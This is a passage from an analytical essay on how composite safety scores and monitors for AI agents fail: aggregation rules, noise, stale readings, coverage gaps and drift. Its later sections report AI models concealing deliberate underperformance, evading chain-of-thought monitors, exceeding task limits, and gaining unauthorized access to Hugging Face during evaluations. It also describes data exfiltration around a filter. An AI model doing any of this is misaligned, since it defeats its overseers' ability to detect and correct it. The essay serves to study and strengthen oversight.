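Interpretation is harder to measure because it requires a measure of the distance between two meanings. Sahoo leaves the choice of measure open and lists this among the framework's limitations. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

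Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed safety check of this kind, which was meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. With a similarity threshold of 0.60, it caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was still 0.96. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports two nearly identical sentences with a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated. The measure responds strongly to wording, and reversing an instruction often takes a single word, whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word.

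All 56 altered instructions in Frias's test had similarities of at least 0.83. If the Control Quality Score used this measure, they would all leave the interpretation input in the normal range. Better embedding models might help, since the best two that Frias tested ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons when both shared the same number of words with the original. But when one of these two replaced the deployed model, it did no better than chance on the texts from the original test. The test sets were small and came from one author's project, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

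The interpretation input also averages over all test instructions before the minimum is applied. An agent that understands 19 instructions perfectly and completely misreads the twentieth, an order to abort, scores 0.95. Taking the minimum stops a high score on one of the six inputs from offsetting a low score on another, but good results can still offset bad ones within a single input. The test takes place before deployment, when a panel can write down what each instruction means. Nobody does this for new orders during a mission, and the framework does not explain how the monitor would update the input's score.

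The belief input depends on what the agent reports about its own confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested such reports on 100 software repair tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They had agents attempt the tasks and then asked agents built on the same model how likely each solution was to work. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the success rate was 22%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, the figures were 73% and 35%.

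Kaddour and colleagues also tried taking the lower of two confidence estimates, one made before the attempt and one made after it. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.32. A statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the gap to 0.01. However, such a correction only shifts the estimates to the right level, so they would still barely distinguish successes from failures.

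Other results are somewhat more favourable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was too high, but describes it as useful for ranking cases by risk. Ranking is less useful to a monitor that compares stated confidence with a fixed threshold. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model with rewards that depended on whether its stated confidence matched the outcome. The model became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail.

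All these studies concern confidence in success, whereas the belief input compares the agent's confidence in an assessment with the operator's. If the agent were overconfident and the operator sceptical, the gap would be large and the monitor would respond. But the gap would be small if the operator had adopted the agent's view, or if the agent reported agreement but did not act on it. The third drone acknowledged the order and largely ignored it. If it had also reported lower confidence in the target, the belief input would have shown no problem.

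Nobody has measured how strongly the six inputs respond to the states they represent. But interpretation and belief are probably the hardest to observe, and a planted document or a false sensor feed would affect them first.

### Control probes

Control probes are the framework's one mechanism for improving the readings themselves. They are small, harmless corrections that operators send during a mission to test whether an agent still responds. A probe might ask a drone to turn a secondary sensor slightly or to report more often on an unimportant channel. Operators then check whether the drone did so correctly and promptly. The agent must not be able to tell probes from ordinary commands, or it could obey the probes and ignore the commands that matter.

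Probes record how an agent actually behaves, so they are much better evidence than the confidence it states, but they need to be frequent. If an agent ignores one command in ten at random, operators need 22 probes for a 90% chance of catching it at least once.

A more serious difficulty is that agents may ignore commands selectively. Sahoo expects an agent to ignore minor corrections before it resists major ones. The third drone could do the opposite, because it has no reason to refuse a small sensor adjustment that does not conflict with its belief about the target. A probe that tested this belief would have to interfere with the target, so it would not be harmless. In the scenario, the commander sends a probe to the three affected drones at minute 23. Sahoo does not report the result, and five minutes later one of the three drones fails to follow a real order.

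### Noise and false alarms

Taking the minimum can also trigger false alarms from chance errors. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.8, all six inputs have a true value of 0.9, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single reading falls below 0.8 about 2.3% of the time, but at least one of the six does so about 13% of the time. With a new set of readings every minute, a 45-minute mission would have about six false alarms. The average of the six readings would fall below 0.8 less than once in a million sets of readings.

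False alarms become more likely with more inputs, since each one is another chance for a low reading. With twelve inputs, the false-alarm rate is 24%. The score is also too low on average. With six inputs whose true value is 0.9, the expected minimum is about 0.84.

In Sahoo's framework, a reading just below 0.8 leads only to closer monitoring, which is tolerable. But the inputs that someone must judge may be much noisier. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the same 13% would apply at the 0.6 boundary, where the drones are no longer allowed to take irreversible actions.

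False alarms give operators a reason to loosen the check on whichever input causes most of them. If one of the six inputs has twice the noise of the others, the false-alarm rate rises from 13% to 25%. Lowering the threshold for that input from 0.8 to 0.7 brings the rate back to 13%. But if the input's true value then falls to 0.75, a single reading will trigger an alarm only 31% of the time, down from 69%. Operators can get the same effect less visibly by changing an input's scale, as when a lower target turned a correction reading of 0.40 into 0.67.

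The noisiest input is often the least observable, so this adjustment would weaken the monitor where it is already weakest. This prediction is based on the operators' incentives. It is unconfirmed because the Control Quality Score is only a proposal and has no record of use.

A better remedy is to average several readings of each input before taking the minimum across inputs. Averaging four readings halves the noise and lowers the false-alarm rate from 13% to about 0.02%. However, it makes the monitor react more slowly and doesn't reduce an error that all four readings share.

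Publishing a margin of error with the score would help operators judge a low value, but the margin is harder to calculate for a minimum than for an average. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* points out that the standard formula for it fails when two inputs tie for lowest. Near-ties are common in a healthy system, where all inputs are close together.

### Denial of governance

An adversary can exploit a monitor that uses the lowest input by pushing one input down. The monitor then takes away the drones' freedom to act, so the adversary does not need to damage them. Sahoo calls this denial of governance, by analogy with denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until nobody can use it.

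If all inputs are healthy, as at minute 0, and an adversary lowers the synchronization input to 0.15, the score falls to 0.15 and all the drones enter the Safe State. With averaging, the score would be 0.83 and the mission would continue. If the adversary jammed the radio link, the low reading would be correct, since a commander without contact has lost control. If the adversary only tampered with the clock, the reading would be falsely low and the shutdown unnecessary. The monitor cannot use the score to distinguish between these two cases.

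Sahoo describes two further versions of the attack. An adversary could plant evidence that a reliable sensor is compromised, so that operators reset correct beliefs. The adversary could also make healthy drones appear to behave strangely, so that operators isolate them and break up the formation.

The proposed defences are varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping their exact values secret, and including such attacks in testing before deployment. Testing is useful against all three versions. Random or secret thresholds help less, because an adversary who can push an input down to 0.15 does not need to know whether the threshold is 0.58 or 0.62. They would hinder someone more if that person wanted to keep a bad reading just high enough to pass.

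The more harm a halt can do, the weaker the case for letting any single input cause one. A needless halt delays a payment agent's work, but halting drones that are watching a river crossing may be what the enemy wants.

### The case for the minimum, and the rules between it and the average

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety-critical scores should use the minimum of their inputs by default. Their argument applies to inputs that depend on one another in series, where the failure of one makes the others meaningless and the whole cannot be more reliable than its weakest part. For example, a fluent answer is worthless if it is false, and helpful advice on committing a crime is still unsafe. They accept rules that give credit for the stronger input when inputs measure separate things and can fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish.

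By this test, the minimum suits some of the drone inputs better than others. Obeying orders does not make a drone safe if it misunderstands them, so interpretation and correction are in series. A partly spent budget, however, does not undermine the other inputs, and a separate limit would control spending without lowering the score.

A second argument for taking the lowest input is that adversaries choose where to attack. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this argument to audits of AI agents, which it grades from 0 to 3 on three aspects of independence. If failure on any one aspect is enough to produce an undeserved good result, an attacker will target the weakest, so any overall score above the lowest of the three grades is too high.

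Ghanem and Al-Bander also compared several rules in a mathematical model of such audits. The mean overstated an audit's worst-case ability to detect faults in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 27% for the minimum and 16% for the product. But the minimum understated that ability in 23% of combinations and the product in 34%. Rarely overstating is not enough to recommend a rule, since a rule that gave almost everything a zero would overstate even less often. They therefore defend the minimum on the more modest grounds that it understates less than the other cautious rules and identifies the weakest aspect. The model's parameters are assumptions, and it favours strict rules because it does not penalise false alarms.

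Gilda and Gilda use HELM Lite, a public leaderboard of language models, to show how much the choice between the average and the minimum can matter. Among 54 models tested on ten tasks, the five with the highest average scores and the five with the highest minimum scores had no model in common. This does not show that ranking by the minimum is better, since such a ranking may largely reflect the task with the harshest scale. The low scores come from hard tasks such as translation, where one typical score is 0.26 on a metric that gives even good translations much less than 1.

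Gilda and Gilda answer the objection that a minimum is too strict by saying that designers can choose a rule between the minimum and the average. An ordered weighted average sorts the readings from highest to lowest and weights each one by its position in that order, regardless of which input it came from. The result is the minimum if all the weight is on the last position, and the ordinary average if the weights are equal. A pessimism parameter describes where a rule lies between the maximum and the minimum. For *n* readings, it is 1 − Σ(*n* − *i*)*w*ᵢ/(*n* − 1), where *w*ᵢ is the weight of the *i*-th highest reading. It equals 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the average and 0 for the maximum.

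One simple rule of this kind averages the two lowest readings. With six inputs, its pessimism is 0.9. The table compares it with the minimum and the average, using the readings from minute 28 and the earlier example of six healthy inputs at 0.9 with noise of 0.05.

| Rule | Score at minute 28 | Score with belief misread as 0.95 | False alarms below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.58, Restricted Autonomy | 0.67, Elevated Monitoring | 13% |
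| Average of the two lowest | 0.625, Elevated Monitoring | 0.69, Elevated Monitoring | about 3% |
| Average of all six | 0.78, Elevated Monitoring | 0.84, normal | less than 0.0001% |

Averaging the two lowest readings removes most of the false alarms and partly accounts for a second failure, but its response at minute 28 is milder unless the designers also raise the thresholds. It protects no better against the misread belief input, which then ranks highest and so has no weight.

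Gilda and Gilda propose limiting how high a weak measurement can read, according to the kind of evidence behind it. A grade from a language model could count for at most 0.70, and a controlled human evaluation for at most 0.95. If the interpretation input in Sahoo's framework came from a language model, the Control Quality Score could then never rise above 0.70, and the drones would spend every mission under Elevated Monitoring. That status would accurately reflect how little the operators know. But a failed input that reads 0.95 would receive the same 0.70 as a healthy one, so the limit would lead to closer monitoring without helping to detect the failure.

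## Why does a badly measured input tend to be recorded as healthy?

When a measurement carries little information about the true state, most monitors assume that all is well and score the input using an expected value, the last good reading, or a signal that normally accompanies a healthy state. This assumption is reasonable because an AI agent in regular use is healthy most of the time, and a monitor that assumed failure whenever a measurement was weak would keep stopping the agent unnecessarily. But it also biases the errors, so if an input fails and the monitor measures it badly, the reading will probably be false-high.

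### When the expected value outweighs the measurement

A common way to estimate an uncertain quantity is to combine each new measurement with an expected value, called the prior, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft and spacecraft, works this way.

Suppose the consistency of the payment agent's stated reasoning is estimated from its history at 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true value has fallen to 0.30, and the sensor reads 0.30, but the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.50. The weight on the reading is 0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 0.50²), or about 0.04. The estimate therefore moves only about 4% of the way from 0.90 to 0.30 and ends at about 0.88.

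| What the monitor receives | Weight on the measurement | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| One reading of 0.30, noise 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.098 |
| Nine readings that average 0.30, noise 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.086 |
| One reading of 0.30, noise 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.045 |

When the monitor reports 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.098, nearly all of the apparent precision comes from the prior, because the standard deviation would be 0.100 with no reading at all. An operator may still think the small standard deviation means that the monitor observed the input well. The true value lies almost six standard deviations below the estimate. With the other four inputs at 0.95, the average is 0.94 and the minimum is 0.88, so neither the average rule nor the minimum rule raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.75.

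A wider prior would help in this case. With a standard deviation of 0.50, the same reading lowers the estimate to 0.60, which is low enough to trigger the minimum. However, noise alone would then push the estimate for a healthy agent at 0.90 below 0.75 in about 27% of measurements, which makes a narrow prior tempting.

A long, uneventful record narrows the prior further. If the monitor treats the true state as constant, 100 readings that average 0.90 reduce the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.045, and the next reading of 0.30 lowers the estimate by less than 0.005. Engineers avoid this by adding some uncertainty at every step, because the state may have changed.

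Something similar can happen to people who use AI systems. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Repeated satisfactory use raises reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to reduce it. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it makes the effect plausible but does not measure it.

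### Missing and stale values

Software that computes a score every minute needs a value for each input each time, even when a sensor breaks, a grading model times out or a log arrives late. The table shows four ways to handle a missing fifth reading in the payment monitor.

| Treatment of the missing reading | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last good value (0.95) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Leave the input out | 0.95 | 0.95 |
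| Fill in the mean of the other four | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Count it as 0 | 0.76 | 0 |

Only the combination of a zero and the minimum triggers the alarm. The first three treatments give the same score as a healthy agent, so an operator who sees only the score cannot tell that a reading is missing. These treatments would be reasonable if readings went missing at random, but a missing reading can be a symptom of the failure itself, as when a fault in the agent also crashes the program that logs its reasoning.

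A repeated value also becomes less accurate with age. Suppose a fresh reading has an error of 0.05 and the true state drifts randomly by about 0.05 an hour. After 24 hours, the error of the old reading is √(0.05² + 24 × 0.05²) = 0.25. If the display still shows 0.95 with the original margin of 0.05, it understates the error by a factor of five.

Kasneci and Kasneci describe a related problem in systems that retrieve documents to support their answers. Such a system may present a claim as well supported even when the evidence is weak or out of date. They use the term "uncertainty laundering" for the step in which a weakly supported result becomes a polished product and loses its original uncertainty. Their recommendations include timestamping retrieved content, which would also suit a monitor's readings. The synchronization input in Sahoo's Control Quality Score goes further, because it falls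 during silence instead of keeping its last value.

### Proxies that agree with the state until it fails

A monitor often measures a proxy, a quantity that is easier to observe than the state itself, and the proxy can look healthy when the state is not. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room indicated that it had closed. The light depended on the electrical command to the valve, not on the valve's position. According to the presidential commission on the accident, the operators took more than two hours to stop the leak.

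The light can be wrong only when the valve sticks, so a long record of normal operation would have made the light look like an excellent indicator.

An AI monitor makes the same substitution if it records an agent's access as revoked when it has only sent the command to revoke it. Citations can also be a misleading proxy. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a retrieved document lends authority to a conclusion that the cited passage does not support. A check that counts citations would score such an answer highly, and would catch the error only if it also compared the passage with the conclusion.

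### One source behind an automatic decision

An error in a reading does more damage when software acts on the reading without comparing it with anything else. MCAS, an automatic system on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) appeared dangerously high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

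On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS, an automated flight-control system, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in 2019 that relying on one sensor had left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading. Five months after the first crash, false readings from one sensor set off the same system on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

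In the terms used for AI monitors, the reading was false-low because it showed the aircraft as closer to a stall than it was. MCAS also had no input for the condition of its sensor, so it treated the sensor as sound, which was an implicit false-high. The second sensor could have revealed the error, and Boeing's later redesign compares the two and disables MCAS when they disagree. This comparison doesn't help if one fault affects both sensors.

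A single source can also be a piece of software, as in the collision of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The automated-driving system misclassified the collision as a side impact. It normally responded to side impacts by pulling out of traffic, so the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. These findings come from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

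The car had several cameras and other sensors, but its decision to move depended on a single classification of the impact. The car wrongly classified a grave situation as a minor side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible. More sensors would have helped only if their data could have changed the classification or blocked the manoeuvre.

### Readings that the AI system produces about itself

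Some inputs depend on what the monitored AI system writes, such as its stated confidence or its chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model produces before it answers or acts. Stated confidence can be usually too high, as it was for Kaddour and colleagues' agents, whose confidence far exceeded their success. A chain of thought is harder to assess because it may be honest, incomplete or misleading.

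Suppose 5% of an agent's runs have failed, and a reviewer marks each run's reasoning as clean or suspicious. The reviewer marks 98% of healthy runs as clean. The value of a clean mark then depends on how often the reviewer also marks failed runs as clean.

| Failed runs that look clean | Chance that a run marked clean has failed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 4.9% |

A clean mark looks the same in all three cases, but with the last figure it provides almost no information, because the chance of failure was already 5% before anyone read the reasoning.

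Monitorability is how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide it into whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. A short explanation can be easy to follow but leave out much of that reasoning. Their method uses a language model to grade both components, which adds another measurement that may be wrong.

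OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could conceal deliberate underperformance and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

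These results show what the model can do when instructed, not how often it conceals anything in normal use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the share of failed runs that look clean rose from 60% to 80%, the number of true flags would halve even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's account gives no sign that this explains the improvement, but the count alone cannot rule it out.

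Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable monitors or evade them completely. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts are alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers, an architecture that passes data through the same layers several times before it produces text. They are less concerned about Astra itself than about the prospect that other companies will adopt the technique and extend it until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

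Most of the published evidence on Astra's monitorability comes from OpenAI's own tests, but outside work helps to interpret it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that Astra can complete with 50% success without any written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which covers only mathematics. The figure is rough because Astra solves almost all the tasks in the test. If it is about right, "tasks that need little reasoning" include some that would take a person half an hour, and a payment agent could do a good deal of harm in a task of that size.

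The AI Security Institute also tested whether Astra stays within the limits of a simulated cybersecurity task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the model often recognized those limits in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. In those runs, a monitor that read the reasoning could have raised an alarm.

Investigators have also found transcripts of models' reasoning useful. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, helped investigate an incident with OpenAI's models in July 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) cites his comment that the inquiry would have been much harder without the transcripts.

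Outsiders depend on the developer for access to a model's raw chain of thought. The evaluation organization METR (2026) obtained it for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account.

Monitorability may be falling further. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors can still catch some sabotage when they see both the reasoning and the actions. A monitor that scores stated reasoning therefore needs a new estimate of that score's sensitivity for each new model, because a score of 0.95 for Astra may carry less information than the same score did for Sol.

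### Coverage as an input of its own

A reading describes only the activity that the monitor sees, so coverage, the share of an agent's activity that reaches the monitor, needs its own measurement. Even a monitor that sees 99% of actions has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 actions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if its misses are independent. It would need 99.99% coverage to have a 99% chance of seeing all 100.

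Misses are often not independent, because a monitor tends to cover or omit whole workloads. Suppose it covers every action in 99 out of 100 tasks and none in the remaining one. Coverage is 99%, but that figure is badly misleading if the unmonitored task is the most dangerous one.

When an input measures a proportion, incomplete coverage leaves a range of possible values. If the monitor sees a share *c* of the actions and a share *r* of these are safe, the safe share of all actions lies between *cr* and *cr* + (1 − *c*). With *r* = 0.95 and coverage of 99%, the range is 0.94 to 0.95. With coverage of 80%, it is 0.76 to 0.96. Reporting 0.95 in both cases means assuming that the unseen actions are as safe as the seen ones.

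*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives an example of how such gaps arise. An agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent could instead send this information to a website in a web address, which the filter does not check. The filter's reading would stay healthy throughout because it would still be accurate for emails.

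The filter in this example also looks for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any. McCann calls rules for abilities that a system lacks "theater" and warns that they create a false sense of coverage. Such rules can also raise a score. If 30 of 40 checks concern things the agent can do and 6 of those fail, the pass rate on the relevant checks is 80%, but the other 10 always pass and raise the overall rate to 85%.

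McCann, who works for a vendor, argues that adding more checks cannot close the gap. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour will comply with a given rule. The theorem rules out a perfect check, but it does not show how often an imperfect one fails. McCann proposes letting the agent act only through a single gateway that examines every request, which would cover every action by design. The gateway would still approve a permitted payment made for a bad reason, and McCann accepts that it would enforce a bad policy faithfully.

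### Which workloads OpenAI monitored in July 2026

The incident that Greenblatt helped investigate took place during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, when the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's chain-of-thought monitors at the time covered many of the largest training runs and a significant majority of the internal use of coding agents, but did not run on the evaluations in which the incident occurred. The company's technical report, also published in August, adds that monitoring had historically focused on coding use and not on research workloads.

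The monitoring gap at OpenAI affected especially risky work, not a random sample of the company's activity. These evaluations tested how well models could attack software, and they ran without the safeguards that protect the company's products. A company-wide coverage figure could have looked high even though the evaluations had no chain-of-thought monitoring.

OpenAI states that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that coverage mattered, but weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behaviour.

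Küsters is more sceptical in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that detecting a problem in one record is different from raising useful alarms across millions. The distinction matters because a monitor that reviews a million runs and wrongly flags one in a thousand produces 1,000 false alarms, and ten real incidents would be hard to find among them. Küsters concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, but that conclusion is too strong without a measured rate of false alarms.

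Coverage also helps little if nobody acts on an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed relevant behaviour in late May, but the people leading the response in early July did not know it was significant.

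OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement extends to all other work with tools. The company has also changed the default for the most severe alerts, and now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Uncertainty is then a reason to pause rather than to continue, which leads to more unnecessary pauses.

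Wider coverage makes up for less informative reasoning only if it grows fast enough. The chance of catching a failure is roughly coverage multiplied by the share of covered failures that the monitor recognizes. In a hypothetical case where coverage rose from 60% to 100% while that share fell from 90% to 54%, the monitor would catch 54% of failures both before and after. OpenAI reported lower monitorability within a few weeks of expanding its coverage, so the rise in coverage alone does not show that detection has improved.

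### Missing monitoring in a risk score

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring weaknesses in AI systems, shows how missing information can make a lack of monitoring look less serious. It sorts more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 types of vulnerability and scores each type from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning higher risk. "Lack of Monitoring / Audit Trails" scores 0.543, in the "Moderate" tier and well below discriminatory outcomes at 0.770.

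The score combines likelihood *L* and impact *I*, each rated up to 5, with five modifiers for the setting in which the system operates. With the framework's default settings, the published values follow from

score = 0.35 × (1 − e^(−3*LI*/25)) + 0.4375

The second term, the modifiers' contribution, is the same for all 29 types. Missing monitoring has an impact of 3 but a likelihood of only 1, because likelihood depends on the number of reported incidents and the researchers assigned just 12 to this type. A likelihood of 4 would raise its score to 0.705 and move it into the "High" tier. Raising its impact to the maximum instead would bring the score to only 0.595.

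The researchers treat missing monitoring as more serious than its moderate score suggests. They describe it as a "visibility void" that makes other failures difficult to detect, diagnose or correct, and they recommend that organizations with immature governance fix it before expanding or certifying their AI systems. This advice is a better guide than the score, because the formula counts missing monitoring as just another weakness and leaves out its effect on how much anyone knows about the other 28.

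Small differences in the score are also not very reliable. Model extraction, the copying of a model through its outputs, has the same 12 incidents but a likelihood of 2, which would raise the score for missing monitoring to 0.617. Muhammad and colleagues report that the score rises by 0.02 to 0.03 when the residual-risk modifier falls from 0.60 to 0.55, but by their formula it should fall by 0.0075.

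A likelihood estimate based on reported incidents can be lowest where monitoring is weakest, because organizations need records to discover many incidents and trace their causes. Those without audit trails will probably report fewer failures, and they may never identify the missing records as a cause.

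## Why does gradual drift in one input fail to show in the composite score?

Even when an input's reading correctly follows a slow decline, the composite score may not raise an alarm. The input contributes only a share of the score, and the score's ordinary random variation can hide a change that small. The decline can also stay hidden because other inputs improve, because the operators keep updating the baseline, or because the reading no longer means what it used to.

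### How an average dilutes a shift in one input

Suppose a monitor averages *k* inputs, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. If one input falls by *d* standard deviations, the average falls by *d*σ/*k*. The errors partly cancel in the average, so its own standard deviation is only σ/√*k*. Measured in its own standard deviations, the average therefore falls by

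(*d*σ/*k*) ÷ (σ/√*k*) = *d*/√*k*

With 16 inputs, a fall of 3 standard deviations in one reading becomes a fall of 0.75 in the average.

How often the failing input triggers an alarm depends on how many false alarms the operators accept. If they accept one per thousand readings, the threshold for the average must be 3.09 standard deviations below its healthy value. The failing input lowers the average by 0.75 standard deviations, so noise must lower it by at least another 2.34 to trigger an alarm, which happens in about 1% of readings.

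The operators could instead put a separate alarm on each of the 16 inputs. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.1%, each alarm needs a stricter threshold of 3.84 standard deviations. But the failing input has already fallen by 3 standard deviations, and noise adds the remaining 0.84 in about 20% of readings. If the input stays at its lower level and the errors are independent between readings, the separate alarms take about 5 readings to catch the fall, while an alarm on the average takes about 100.

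The delay matters more when the decline is gradual. Suppose an input at 0.95 loses 0.01 a week and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.05. An alarm on that input alone has an even chance of sounding in week 19, when the input has fallen to 0.76. An alarm on the average of 16 inputs doesn't have an even chance of sounding until week 62, when the input has fallen to 0.33.

Separate alarms have the opposite weakness. If an update makes the agent slightly worse at everything and all 16 inputs fall by 0.75 standard deviations, no single reading looks unusual, but the average falls by 3 of its own standard deviations.

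| Inputs that fall | Fall in each, in standard deviations | Average catches it | Separate alarms catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 6% | 36% |
| 4 | 3 | 46% | 59% |
| 5 | 3 | 75% | 68% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 46% | 2% |

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average doubles, and a fall of 3 in one input lowers the average by less than 0.4 of that standard deviation.

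### Drift in a few inputs and drift in many

Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, compared rules for detecting a shift in a network of sensors. They simulated 100 sensors, with the readings of some shifting by one standard deviation at an unknown moment. They set every rule to give one false alarm in about 5,000 observations, then counted how many observations each rule needed to detect the shift.

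The maximum rule responds to the sensor with the strongest evidence of a shift. The summed rule adds up the evidence from all the sensors, including the noise from those that have not shifted. A mixture rule, which assumes that about a tenth of the sensors have shifted, gives little weight to sensors with weak evidence.

| Sensors that shift, out of 100 | Maximum rule | Summed rule | Mixture rule |
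|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The summed rule takes twice as long as the maximum rule to detect a shift in one sensor, but it is more than three times as fast when all the sensors shift. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found a similar pattern with 10 sensors, where the maximum rule was faster when one or two sensors shifted and the summed rule was faster when three or more did.

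For large networks, *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) calls a change sparse if the number of sensors it affects is small compared with the square root of the total, and recommends the maximum for such changes. The square root also follows from the dilution formula. If *m* of *k* inputs each fall by *d* standard deviations, the average falls by *md*/√*k* of its own standard deviations, which equals *d* when *m* is √*k*.

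Designers rarely know in advance how many inputs will drift, so they have good reason to use both kinds of alarm. If the 16-input monitor's 0.1% false-alarm allowance is split equally between the average and the separate alarms, the monitor catches the single large fall about 16% of the time and the small general fall about 39% of the time. Each rate is only slightly below that of the better design for that case used alone. Xie and Siegmund tested a similar combination on 400 sensors, pairing a mixture rule tuned to few shifts with one tuned to many. When a single sensor shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair needed 17.8 observations to detect the shift, compared with 23.3 for one rule with an intermediate setting.

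### When other inputs improve

A decline in one input can also fail to show in the score because another input improves at the same time. Suppose the payment company spends 15 weeks cleaning up its supplier database, and the record-matching input rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Over the same weeks, the consistency of the agent's stated reasoning falls from 0.95 to 0.80. With the other three inputs at 0.95, the average stays at 0.92 throughout. This gradual compensation would hide the decline even in a score with no noise.

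Sometimes the same change improves one input and worsens another. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) point out in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI systems deteriorate, that optimizing a model for speed or safety constraints can make it worse at something else. Training a model on new cases can also make it lose what it learned from old ones. In one study they cite, GPT-4 took the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and changed 25.5% of its answers. If as many answers had changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, its total score would have stayed the same.

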